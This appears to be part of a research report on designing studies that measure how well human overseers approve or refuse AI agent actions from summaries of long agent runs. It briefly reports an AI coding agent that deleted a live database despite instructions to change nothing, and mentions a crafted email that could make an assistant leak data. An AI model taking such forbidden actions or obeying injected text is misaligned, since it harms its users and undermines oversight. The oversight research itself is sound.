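To measure how well overseers decide, researchers need agent runs that end in a request for approval, and a reference answer for each request, meaning the verdict they will treat as correct. The runs can come from real incidents, from ordinary work that experts have labelled, or from harmless runs in which somebody has planted a danger.

### Incidents, ordinary runs and planted dangers

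Test cases can come from real incidents or from demonstrations, but a real incident proves that a danger occurs in practice, while a demonstration is weak evidence that overseers will meet it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) separates harm that somebody suffered from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry classifies this as real harm. It classifies a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

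Incidents alone make a poor test set because they include no acceptable requests, which are needed to measure the false-alarm rate. Many reports also lack details that a test case needs. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases, but that figure covers only the reports that say whether the user noticed. Harm that nobody notices is never reported, and it may well be the kind that is hardest to spot in a summary.

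Ordinary runs are more representative, but people disagree about what went wrong in them. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students marked the step where the decisive error entered in more than a thousand failed runs, which averaged 156 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. People agree much more often about whether a run succeeded. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer for between 89.2% and 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent. Approval is also a yes-or-no question, so experts may agree on whether to approve an action even when they disagree about which fact decides it, and researchers should record the two judgments separately.

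Dangerous requests are also rare in ordinary work. If 0.1% of requests were dangerous, experts would have to label about 50,000 to find 50 dangerous ones, and any they missed would be wrongly labeled acceptable in the test set.

Planting a danger in a run is the easiest way to get many dangerous cases. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) lists six properties that an edit can change: how harmful the action's direct result is, how many people or things it affects, how vulnerable they are, how much else depends on them, whether anyone can step in before it takes effect, and whether anyone can undo it. In the storage run, researchers could make another team depend on the files, add a wildcard that widens the deletion, or set the bucket not to keep old versions.

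Test sets with planted errors tend to contain many short runs. Zhang and colleagues compare their collection with Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs with artificial errors, averaging 7.5 steps each. People reviewed only 100 of those runs. Datasets count steps differently, but runs that short are of little use for testing summaries because there is hardly anything to leave out. *ATBench* (2026) has a protocol for long runs in which the danger takes effect late, and people audit the full set.

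By planting a danger, testers can learn whether overseers catch that kind of danger, but not how often overseers will meet it. It therefore makes sense to copy the mechanism from an incident, such as the out-of-date file in the DataTalks.Club case, and plant it in an ordinary long run. Most of the acceptable requests can come from unedited runs.

### Whose verdict counts as correct

One possible reference answer is the overseer's own verdict after reading the full record. It needs no experts, but it is biased against the summary. Suppose an overseer is right 90% of the time from the full record, and also 90% of the time from a summary that has lost nothing important, with independent slips in each reading. The two verdicts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens

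0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time. With the overseer's own verdict as the standard, the full record scores 100% and the summary 82%, although the summary did no harm. This is why Cosman and colleagues used each radiologist's own reading mainly to compare compressed images with each other, since all of them suffer the same penalty.

With agent runs, the bias can also go the other way. An overseer who overlooks step 212 in the full record will approve the deletion whether they read the full record or the summary. The two verdicts then match, so the comparison shows no loss from the summary's omission.

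A panel of experts who discuss each case is usually a better standard, but its weakness is that the experts can't agree on some cases. Cosman and colleagues left out disputed scans and could not say which way this had biased the result. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs for unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or poor support. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each run and a label needed two votes, but in some coding runs no two of them chose the same step.

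Suppose a panel disagrees on 20 of 100 cases, and that shortening the summary lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points on the clear cases and 20 on the disputed ones. The true loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points, but researchers who drop the disputed cases will report 2. If overseers instead guess on the disputed cases regardless of summary length, shortening doesn't lower accuracy there, so the true loss is 1.6 points and dropping those cases slightly overstates it. It is safer to keep the disputed cases and score the whole set twice, first counting them all as dangerous and then counting them all as acceptable. If the same summary length is preferred both times, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of length.

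Researchers can avoid relying on opinion by running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where it can do no real harm. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) judges agents partly by their tool calls and the resulting changes, so an agent's statement that it shared a file doesn't count as evidence that it did. But a sandbox can only reveal harms that its builders included. If they left out a service that reads the files once a quarter, or a law that requires the company to keep them, a dangerous deletion will look harmless.

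### Replaying the run

A sandbox shows what happened after an action, but the run might have ended the same way without it. Replaying the run with a different action tests this. *ReplayRCA* applies this method to failed runs in a simulated back office, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records for an online retailer. The software restores the exact state before a chosen step by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result matches the recorded one. It then carries out a different action and lets the same agent continue alone. It does this five times, and five more times with the agent's original action as a placebo. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo.

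The placebo is necessary because agents often recover without help. When the software restarted failed runs at a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer the complete email that the task required. Sending a better email at step 43 led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo, a gain of 80 percentage points. One AI model had proposed a different refund at step 42. None of the continuations with that change succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so it scored −60 percentage points.

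The test set began with 792 first attempts by agents at generated tasks. Of these, 124 ended in a clean failure, and the agents tried each of those tasks twice more. On 78 tasks, they failed at least two of the three attempts. Those failures and 65 successful runs gave 143 candidates. The software replayed each candidate five times from its first irreversible action, without changing anything. The researchers kept failures that recovered in at most one replay and successes that succeeded again in at least four. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps, and 41 successes.

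The filter makes the reference answers reliable, but it removes 40 runs whose outcomes depended more on chance, much as a panel removes disputed cases. It may also leave few cases from stronger agents. In a further trial, a stronger agent made 210 attempts and produced only three repeated failures, and the filter rejected all three.

Replay also doesn't necessarily find the original mistake. An agent may skip the refund policy at step 5 and issue the wrong refund at step 40, and correcting either step could make the run succeed. Many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, checked 596 failed customer-service runs by replay and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the task.

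When an agent asks for approval, researchers already know which step to test. They can restore the state just before the request, then allow the deletion in five continuations and refuse it in five others. If the other team's service breaks in all five continuations with the deletion and in none without it, the right answer is to refuse. If the service breaks in both groups, something earlier in the run caused the damage, and refusing the deletion wouldn't have prevented it.

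### The storage bucket and its harmless twin

The cleanest test uses pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. Suppose that at step 9 of the storage run, the agent prints a list of the company's services and their owners. The list includes invoice-export and storage-report. Invoice-export belongs to another team and keeps its working files in the bucket. Storage-report is the engineer's own script, which writes a small usage file to every bucket each night and skips any bucket that no longer exists. Researchers can then make two versions of the run.

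| Part of the case | Dangerous case | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Step 212, last line of the access log | invoice-export wrote to the bucket yesterday | storage-report wrote to the bucket yesterday |
| The other 599 steps | Same | Same |
| Requested action | Delete the bucket | Delete the bucket |
| Result in the sandbox | The other team's service fails | Nothing breaks |
| Reference answer | Refuse | Approve |

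Both names appear in the list at step 9 of each version, so neither looks out of place. They also have the same number of characters, so the records are equally long. The agent must not comment on the log line later, because the later steps would then have to differ too. The sandboxes must also match the records, so invoice-export uses the bucket only in the dangerous version.

If the summary omits the line, the overseer can't tell the twins apart and has to treat them alike. The catch rate minus the false-alarm rate therefore gives a simple measure of how much the decisive fact influences decisions. If f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the rate at which overseers refuse the harmless twin, subtracting it from the retention audit's formula for the catch rate leaves r × (s − f). With the earlier figures of r = 0.8, s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, that is 0.68. An overseer who refuses everything has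 a perfect catch rate but scores zero. Asif and colleagues' results show why the harmless twin is needed. Under attack, the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 completed an unsafe action in only 4% of runs, but it also completed only 74% of the harmless twins.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure to test AI models on 300 pairs. The changed fact concerned whether anyone had authorised the action, whether a rule allowed it, what it would do, or whether its purpose and recipient were within what people had agreed to. Every pair had passed automatic checks, but when two people independently reviewed 120 of them, both fully approved only 105. One model blocked unsafe actions 58.8 percentage points more often than safe ones when asked for a verdict, but only 1.7 points more often when it could choose its own next action. People may be less affected by how the question is asked,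 but a test should still ask overseers to approve or refuse, as the real product does, instead of asking them to rate the danger.

*Agent Safety From Within* (2026) requires the safe and unsafe runs in a pair to match on everything else a reader could use, but most of its unsafe runs differed from every safe run in several ways. When no edit could produce a matching safe run, the researchers chose the safe run with the same setting, tools and user that shared the most words with the unsafe one.

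### Cases that give themselves away

A planted danger can look artificial. Real engineers rarely name a bucket "critical-do-not-delete", and real access logs don't include notes on why an entry matters. Overseers who notice such signs will find the planted danger without reading the way they would at work. Before the test, researchers can show both versions of each pair to people who know real logs and ask which one somebody edited. If they are right much more than half the time, the edits need more work.

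A run's length can also give the answer away. Naagarajan and Streif found that the number of steps alone ranked a failed run above a successful one about 72% of the time. In the datasets they examined, a rule that always blamed the last step was right in 67% to 96% of cases. Wording can mislead too. A detector that compared the text of runs scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer but 0.55, close to chance, when another model did. Researchers should try a few crude rules on their own test cases, such as refusing every request from a run of above-average length. If half the cases are dangerous, each rule should be right only about half the time.

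The agent's style is a subtler cue to the right answer. In *ReplayRCA*, every failed run in the oversight test came from one of three weaker agents, while 18 of the 25 successful runs came from a stronger one. A supervisor could have scored well by recognising which agent produced each run. That shortcut would cause more false alarms on the weaker agents' successes, but a check in *ReplayRCA* found fewer, 8% compared with 18% for the stronger agent's. A safer design takes equal numbers of dangerous and acceptable cases from the same agent.

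Some cases have no right answer because the trajectory doesn't contain enough information. If the access log lists the writer only as "unknown", neither approval nor refusal is clearly correct, and a sensible overseer would ask for more information. Researchers should either remove such cases from the main score or let overseers choose "find out more" and count that answer separately. Asif and colleagues label runs "indeterminate" when a broken tool or similar failure cut them short, and treat disagreement between judges as a different problem. Researchers must keep cases that can be decided from the full record but not from the summary, because the test is meant to find them.

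### Stress, field and enriched sets

The results also depend on the mix of cases. The European Society of Radiology distinguishes three kinds of test set. A stress set contains only hard cases that compression is likely to damage. A field set contains normal and abnormal cases in the proportions that doctors see in practice. An enriched set falls between the two.

For approvals, a stress set might consist of runs in which the decisive fact appears once, in a log, hundreds of steps before the request. Such a set is the quickest way to find out whether a summary length can fail, but its catch rate will be lower than in everyday use. A field set gives realistic rates but wastes most of the overseers' time, because at a base rate of 0.1%, a thousand requests would contain about one dangerous case. Most reader studies therefore need enriched sets, and researchers can insert the real base rate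 into the cost formula afterwards. Results for the hard cases should appear separately, because an average over a mixed set can hide a serious weakness. The society warns that compression may have a negligible effect overall and yet make an inexperienced reader miss a difficult finding.

Inserting the real base rate is valid only if overseers would behave the same way when danger is rare, and research on visual search suggests they wouldn't. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment where people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the effect also occurs in airport screeners and drivers and is hard to eliminate.

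*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, where about 1% of cases then showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

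The rarity of targets mainly changes how much evidence people want before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" when targets were rare, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be overestimated.

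An enriched set may therefore rank two summary lengths correctly while making both look safer than they are. Suppose the catch rates of 0.90 and 0.70 in the earlier cost example came from a test in which half the requests were dangerous. In the standard model, the overseer forms an impression of how dangerous each request is and refuses it when that impression exceeds a threshold. Impressions of dangerous and acceptable requests follow two bell curves of equal width. If the rarity of dangerous requests raises the threshold enough to lower the long summary's catch rate to 0.80, the same rise lowers the short summary's to 0.53. False alarm rates also fall, to about 2% and 1% respectively. At a base rate of 2%, the cost per request rises from 0.35 to 0.52 with the long summary and from 0.65 to 0.96 with the short one, which is hardly better than refusing every request unread.

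The size of the shift for approvals is uncertain, because these experiments used images and scenes instead of text. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Overseers seldom get such quick feedback, so their shift may be smaller. Researchers should also withhold feedback during the test, since it would teach overseers how common the planted dangers are.

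Making dangerous requests rarer in the test helps only partly. At one dangerous request in ten, a test with 50 dangerous cases already needs 450 acceptable ones, and the miss rate in the laboratory experiment was still only about half as high at one target in ten as at one in a hundred. Hiding known cases in real work, as Evans and colleagues did, comes closest to measuring the true catch rate, but an organisation can do this only once its approval system is running.

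## Measuring decisions as summaries get shorter

Before an approval system goes into use, a reader study can show how decisions change as summaries get shorter. Researchers first fix the summariser's model version, instructions and settings so that only the length varies. They also generate and save every summary before the first reader starts, so that all readers judge the same text.

A reasonable study would test five summary lengths and the full record. For the storage run, the summaries could be 120, 240, 600, 1,200 and 2,400 words long. To show where decisions begin to suffer, the shortest should be clearly too short, and the longest should be long enough that more words would make little difference. Nobody will read all 150,000 words of the full record, so readers given it will have to search it as they would any log, and they may do worse than readers of a good summary.

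### Who reads what

Radiologists in reader studies often see the same scan several times. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), FDA guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on scans, recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the cases. *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians* covers studies with gaps ranging from a few hours to two months. According to the review, people may remember difficult cases for a long time, and their standards can drift if the gap is long.

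Readers' memory is a bigger problem with summaries, because someone who has read that the invoice-export service uses the bucket will still know it when a 120-word summary leaves it out. Each reader should therefore judge each run only once. *AgentGUI* (2026) did this when it compared two tools for viewing agent runs. Its eight participants each studied two runs on different tasks, one in each tool.

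Different people then have to read the same run at different lengths. The FDA suggests a Latin square, a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and column. With six sets of cases and six groups of readers, it could look like this (lengths in words).

| Readers | Cases A | Cases B | Cases C | Cases D | Cases E | Cases F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 120 | 240 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | Full |
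| Group 2 | 240 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | Full | 120 |
| Group 3 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | Full | 120 | 240 |
| Group 4 | 1,200 | 2,400 | Full | 120 | 240 | 600 |
| Group 5 | 2,400 | Full | 120 | 240 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Group 6 | Full | 120 | 240 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

Every group reads summaries of every length, and every case appears at every length, so careful readers and hard cases affect the results for each length equally. No reader should judge both the dangerous and the harmless version of a case, so half of each group gets one version and half gets the other. This requires at least two readers per group, or twelve in all.

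In real use, overseers would get used to one summary length. It makes sense, then, for readers to finish all their cases at one length before moving to the next, with a computer shuffling the order of the lengths and of the cases within each. Readers should practise first on cases that aren't in the test.

For each case, the software records the verdict, the reader's confidence, the time taken and any parts of the trajectory the reader opened. Readers should be able to open the trajectory only if the real product allows it. The FDA's guidance suggests asking for the yes-or-no decision before a rating, and calls for catch rates to be calculated from the decision. Readers who refuse should also say why, since an overseer might refuse to delete the bucket because its name looks odd, without noticing the other team's service. Cosman and colleagues criticised the usual scoring in radiology on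 similar grounds, because a reader who overlooks a tumor but marks a harmless speck in the same image gets credit for finding disease.

### Free time and equal time

An experiment with no time limit shows what would happen if an organisation adopted a given summary length and let overseers set their own pace. It also provides the reading times for the cost formula. But people generally spend longer on longer summaries, so it can't separate the benefit of more facts from the benefit of more time.

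In the other version, every case stays on the screen for the same time, say two minutes. At 240 words a minute, a reader can read a 240-word summary twice but can only skim one of 1,200 words. This version shows which length leads to the best decisions in a fixed time, which an organisation needs to know if its overseers have a queue of requests. If the longer summary improves decisions only when overseers can take as long as they like, the organisation should adopt it only if it can give them that time.

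The time limit has to be strict. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used a timer that turned red after five minutes but let people continue, which kept the sessions on schedule but didn't equalise reading time. The limit should also be realistic. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which people approved or refused actions after runs of up to 12 steps. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on the approval screen. Overseers who work at that pace won't read 1,200 words. The two versions also need different readers or different cases, because someone who had read one version would remember the case when reading the other.

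### Worse judgement or a different threshold

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that readers of the 1,200-word summaries have a catch rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, while readers of the 240-word summaries have rates of 0.70 and 0.03. Readers of the short summaries refuse fewer dangerous actions and fewer acceptable ones. They may be worse at telling the two apart, or just more willing to approve.

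Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It uses the earlier model of two bell curves and a threshold for refusing. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. For the long summaries, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. For the short ones, it is 0.52 − (−1.88), or about 2.4. Readers of the short summaries are therefore worse at telling dangerous actions from acceptable ones. If d′ had stayed at 2.9, readers with a false-alarm rate of 0.03 would have caught 85% of dangerous actions. So of the 20-point drop in dangerous actions caught, roughly 15 points come from readers being worse at telling the actions apart and 5 from their being more willing to approve.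 Calculating the two effects in the opposite order gives 12 points and 8 points, respectively.

An overseer's accuracy can fall because it has become stricter about what it approves, even if it is no worse at telling good actions from bad ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The researchers varied only the accompanying account of how carefully an assistant had checked the recommendation. Accuracy was 80% with no account and 70% with the most detailed one. But the models still caught almost every error, and d′, which measures how well they told correct recommendations from incorrect ones, rose slightly from 2.4 to 2.7. Accuracy fell because they rejected 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%. Since the models always had the evidence they needed,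 the experiment can't show what happens when a decisive fact is missing.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Researchers can draw it from the confidence ratings. They first count only the most confident refusals as refusals, then add the less confident ones, then the hesitant approvals, and so on. They plot both rates at each step.

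The area under the ROC curve is a common measure, but it can make an important difference look small. Under the bell-curve model, the areas for the two summaries are 0.98 and 0.96, even though one group of readers misses three times as many dangerous actions as the other. The area gives weight to thresholds that no overseer would use. The FDA recommends a measure based on the ROC curve for the primary analysis and the two rates at the reader's actual threshold as a secondary result. For approvals, the reverse seems better, because the consequences for the organisation depend on the threshold its overseers actually use.

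The shape of the curve can show whether asking overseers to refuse more readily would help. With a 2% base rate and the earlier costs, the best threshold for the short summary under the bell-curve model gives a false-alarm rate of 18% and a catch rate of 93%. Moving to that threshold would reduce the cost per request from 0.65 to 0.33, close to the 0.30 for the long summary at its own best threshold. The organisation could then keep the short summary and retrain its overseers to refuse more readily.

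But the same rates, 0.70 for refusing dangerous actions and 0.03 for refusing acceptable ones, could have another cause. Suppose the short summary omits the decisive fact in 31% of dangerous cases, making them look identical to acceptable ones. Readers catch all the other dangerous cases. If readers then become cautious enough to refuse 18% of acceptable actions, they catch only 75% of dangerous ones, and the cost rises to 0.70. The ROC curve climbs steeply and then bends into a straight line, because beyond the bend readers are only guessing. Since a summary usually either includes a fact or omits it, researchers should draw the curve from the ratings instead of assuming the bell-curve shape.

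### From error rates to cost

For each summary length, the cost formula combines the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the reading time into one number. All the figures in the table are invented, and those for 240 and 1,200 words are the same ones used earlier.

| Words | Minutes | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Cost, 2% dangerous | Cost, 0.1% dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 1.23 | 0.09 |
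| 240 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 2.4 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 600 | 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 2.7 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1,200 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 2,400 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

As summaries get longer, the cost falls while the extra words prevent expensive mistakes, then rises once they mostly take up time. At a 2% base rate, the cost is lowest at 1,200 words, but it is nearly as low anywhere from 600 to 2,400. Cutting the summary from 240 words to 120 almost doubles it. At a 0.1% base rate, the cost is lowest at 240 words even though d′ keeps rising to the end of the table, so the length with the best discrimination is not necessarily the best one to use.

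The result of a comparison can reverse if the share of wrong recommendations in the test set differs from the share in actual use. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the models missed 1.4% of errors without an account of the checking and none with a detailed one. Half the recommendations in the test set were wrong. If a miss counts as 100 penalty points and a false alarm as 1, the detailed account does much better on that set, averaging 0.30 points per decision against 0.90 without an account. If only 2% of recommendations were wrong and the models behaved the same way, the detailed account would do worse, averaging 0.59 points against 0.41.

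Each point on the plot is an estimate, so the true lowest point may be at a neighbouring length. Cosman and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through their results at different compression levels and used a method called the bootstrap to find its margin of error. They recalculated the curve 1,000 times, each time using readers and images drawn at random from the original sets, allowing repeats. Using this method for cost gives 1,000 cost curves, and the spread of their lowest points shows how precisely the study has located the best length.

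### Showing that a shorter summary is no worse

An organisation may want to know whether it can shorten its current summaries without making decisions much worse. Finding no statistically significant difference between the long and short versions doesn't show that they are equivalent, though researchers often conclude that it does. Suppose readers catch 45 of 50 dangerous actions with the long summary and 40 of 50 with the short one. The difference isn't significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 4. A study this small could easily miss a serious loss, as some of the imaging studies could have.

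A non-inferiority test requires positive evidence that the short summary causes an acceptably small loss. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They conclude that the short summary is non-inferior only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that margin. With a 10-point margin, the 50-case study fails the test because a loss of 24 points is still plausible.

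*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* applies this standard to approvals. One group of 20 people used a screen that stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, and another group of 20 used a chronological log. The screen group approved 103 of 120 acceptable requests, and the log group approved 105 of 120. After adjustment, the screen group's approval rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. Because that interval includes losses of more than five points, the paper doesn't claim that the screen preserves legitimate approvals within a five-point margin.

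The number of cases depends mostly on the margin. If the true catch rate is p in both arms (the groups of readings being compared) and the margin is M, each arm needs about

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / M²

independent dangerous cases. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing a summary that is worse by the full margin to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing one that is truly no worse. At a catch rate of 0.85, a 5-point margin needs about 800 dangerous cases per arm and a 10-point margin about 200. Halving the margin quadruples the number. In ordinary work with a 2% base rate, it would take 40,000 requests to find 800 dangerous ones.

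The margin should depend on the harm from missed dangerous actions and the reading time saved. At a 2% base rate, losing 5 points of catch rate adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.10 per request, equivalent to five minutes of reading. Cutting a summary from 1,200 words to 240 saves only four minutes, so even a 5-point margin is too wide. The break-even margin is 4 points, which needs about 1,250 dangerous cases per arm to test. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same 5-point loss is equivalent to only 15 seconds of reading, so a wider margin is reasonable.

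The false-alarm rate needs a separate margin. If the rate is 0.05, testing a 5-point margin takes about 300 acceptable cases per arm. Testing several lengths also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Destounis and colleagues allowed for this by using 98.33% intervals for their three comparisons of mammograms. Researchers could instead test the lengths from longest to shortest and stop at the first failure, which requires no correction for multiple comparisons.

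A summary can also pass by matching a poor baseline, such as people who search the full record and miss half of the dangerous actions. Researchers should therefore report the catch rate at each length as well as the differences.

### Many readers and many cases

The figure of 800 refers to independent cases, and repeated readings of the same case aren't independent. If one person overlooks a fact buried in a summary, others probably will too. Suppose 20 people each judge the same 40 dangerous actions at one length, for a total of 800 readings. If the correlation between two people's verdicts on the same case is 0.2, then the 20 verdicts on each case provide as much information about the catch rate as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 4, independent ones. The 800 readings are then equivalent to about 170 independent ones. A comparison between lengths is less affected, because the same cases appear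 at every length and their difficulty partly cancels out.

Multi-reader multi-case analysis accounts for variation among both readers and cases. The most common version models a reader's score at a given length as the sum of an overall average, the effect of the length, the reader's general skill, that reader's particular response to the length, and an error that depends on which cases were in the test. Adding cases reduces the error, but only adding readers can show whether the response to the length is typical, since some people may cope well with 240 words while others miss a lot.

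Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, started from an earlier study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two types of magnetic resonance image. They calculated how many cases a new study would need to detect a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve. It would need 134 cases with eight readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases wouldn't be enough. If the researchers wanted conclusions only about the five particular readers, 126 cases would be enough, but the result might not hold for anyone else.

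Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. Many studies have few readers, and *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six in its review of the field. A closer model for summaries is *Four-dimensional Computed Tomography Imaging in Primary Hyperparathyroidism*, which tested whether doctors could find diseased glands in the neck with fewer of the images that a full scan produces. Each of its five rounds used a different combination of images. The researchers calculated from a small pilot study that they needed at least nine readers and 30 cases per round, and they recruited 13 readers.

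A pilot is just as important for summaries, because nobody has published the correlations for this task. The Latin square also differs from the five designs that Hillis and Schartz's program covers, so researchers would have to adapt the calculation or simulate the study. They could analyze the verdicts with a regression that predicts each one from the summary's length and allows for differences between readers and between cases. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* used this kind of regression for its 960 decisions.

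### Why cheaper measures fall short

Text-overlap scores need no readers, because they count the words or phrases that a summary shares with a reference text. But two 400-word summaries can share 399 words and still require opposite verdicts, if one names invoice-export as the bucket's user and the other names storage-report. Similarly, the European Society of Radiology says that simple measures of pixel differences don't track diagnostic performance well.

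Comparing which questions can be answered from two texts is better, but it counts every question equally. Claypoole and colleagues take all the questions that can be answered from at least one of two documents, and define the distance between the documents as the fraction that can be answered from only one. If 100 questions can be answered from a record, and all but the decisive one can be answered from its summary, the distance is only 0.01. A retention audit counts only the decisive facts, but it doesn't measure whether readers notice them.

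Readers' preferences depend on what researchers ask and whom they ask. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people rank three short presentations of an agent's work and the full Magentic-UI interface. On average, the full interface came last for overall preference but first for how well people thought it would help them check the work. Each of the four options received at least one first place and one last place for overall preference. An organisation that picked the most popular summary would learn which one people were comfortable with, but little about whether it made their approvals safer.

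A more dangerous problem is that people can become more confident in their wrong approvals. In a later experiment with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people wrongly accepted an incorrect answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, too small a difference for a study of that size to establish. Confidence can't replace the verdict, but it is still worth recording because it is used to plot the ROC curve and shows whether people know when they are likely to be wrong.

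### AI models as stand-in readers

AI models could read thousands of summaries overnight, and each run can start with no memory of the last. If people make the approval decisions in real use, a model's usefulness as a test subject depends on how closely its mistakes resemble theirs.

The evidence on whether language models can stand in for people in such studies is mixed. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison based on 156 published experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes. In a study of summaries, a model could therefore make worse decisions at a length that people handle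 well.

Smaller studies have found other mismatches between people and models. Gröner and Chiou (*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, 2026) compared 30 people with simulations by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found that the model's biases and lack of depth made its simulations inaccurate. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labelling a comment as written by a person or an AI swayed people's judgements of its logic more than models' judgements. In healthcare decisions, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that models could reliably simulate some stages of people's thinking but differed systematically from people on the consequential decisions. None of these studies tested approvals, but an approval is a consequential decision, and a summary's apparent source may well affect how much an overseer trusts it.

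An AI stand-in's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be inaccurate. In *EuroExec* (2026), which tested AI models on executives' decisions, an AI judge's scores correlated better with human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other, but the judge rated the best answers too high and the worst too low. A stand-in with similar errors might rank summary lengths correctly but give the wrong catch rates, which would distort the measured effect of shortening summaries.

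Running one model many times is not a substitute for testing many different readers. Two of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested changed their decision between repeated runs in only about 1% of cases. Models differed much more from each other. With the most detailed account of the checking, one model wrongly rejected 96% of correct recommendations and another 30%, so the choice of model could determine the result. More capable models may also be worse stand-ins for people, because they are less likely to tire or skip the last third of a 2,400-word summary. A study that relied on them would probably favor summaries that are too long for people.

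Models can still reduce the number of human readings if researchers correct for the difference between the model's decisions and people's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes having a model rate every case and people rate a subset, with more human ratings where the model predicts people poorly. In the simplest correction, researchers subtract the model's average from people's average on the cases both rated, then add the result to the model's overall average. Suppose a model catches 92% of 1,000 dangerous actions. On another 200, it catches 91% and people catch 78%, which is 13 points lower. The estimate for people on the 1,000 is then 92 − 13 = 79%.

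This correction removes the model's average bias if the 200 cases are a random sample, but it may not add much precision. If people and the model disagree on 17% of the shared cases, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, the same as from the 200 human verdicts alone. Hullman and colleagues also caution that the gains may be small when people's behavior varies a lot. The correction is worthwhile only when the model can predict which cases people will miss.

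AI readers are more useful for preparing a study. They can find ambiguous cases and test the software before anyone recruits people. They can also help rule out summary lengths that are too short. If several strong models can't distinguish a dangerous case from a closely matched harmless one by reading the summaries, the decisive fact is probably missing, and people won't find it either. Success shows that the fact is present, but measuring how often people would notice it still requires human readers.

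## What people have caught and missed in experiments

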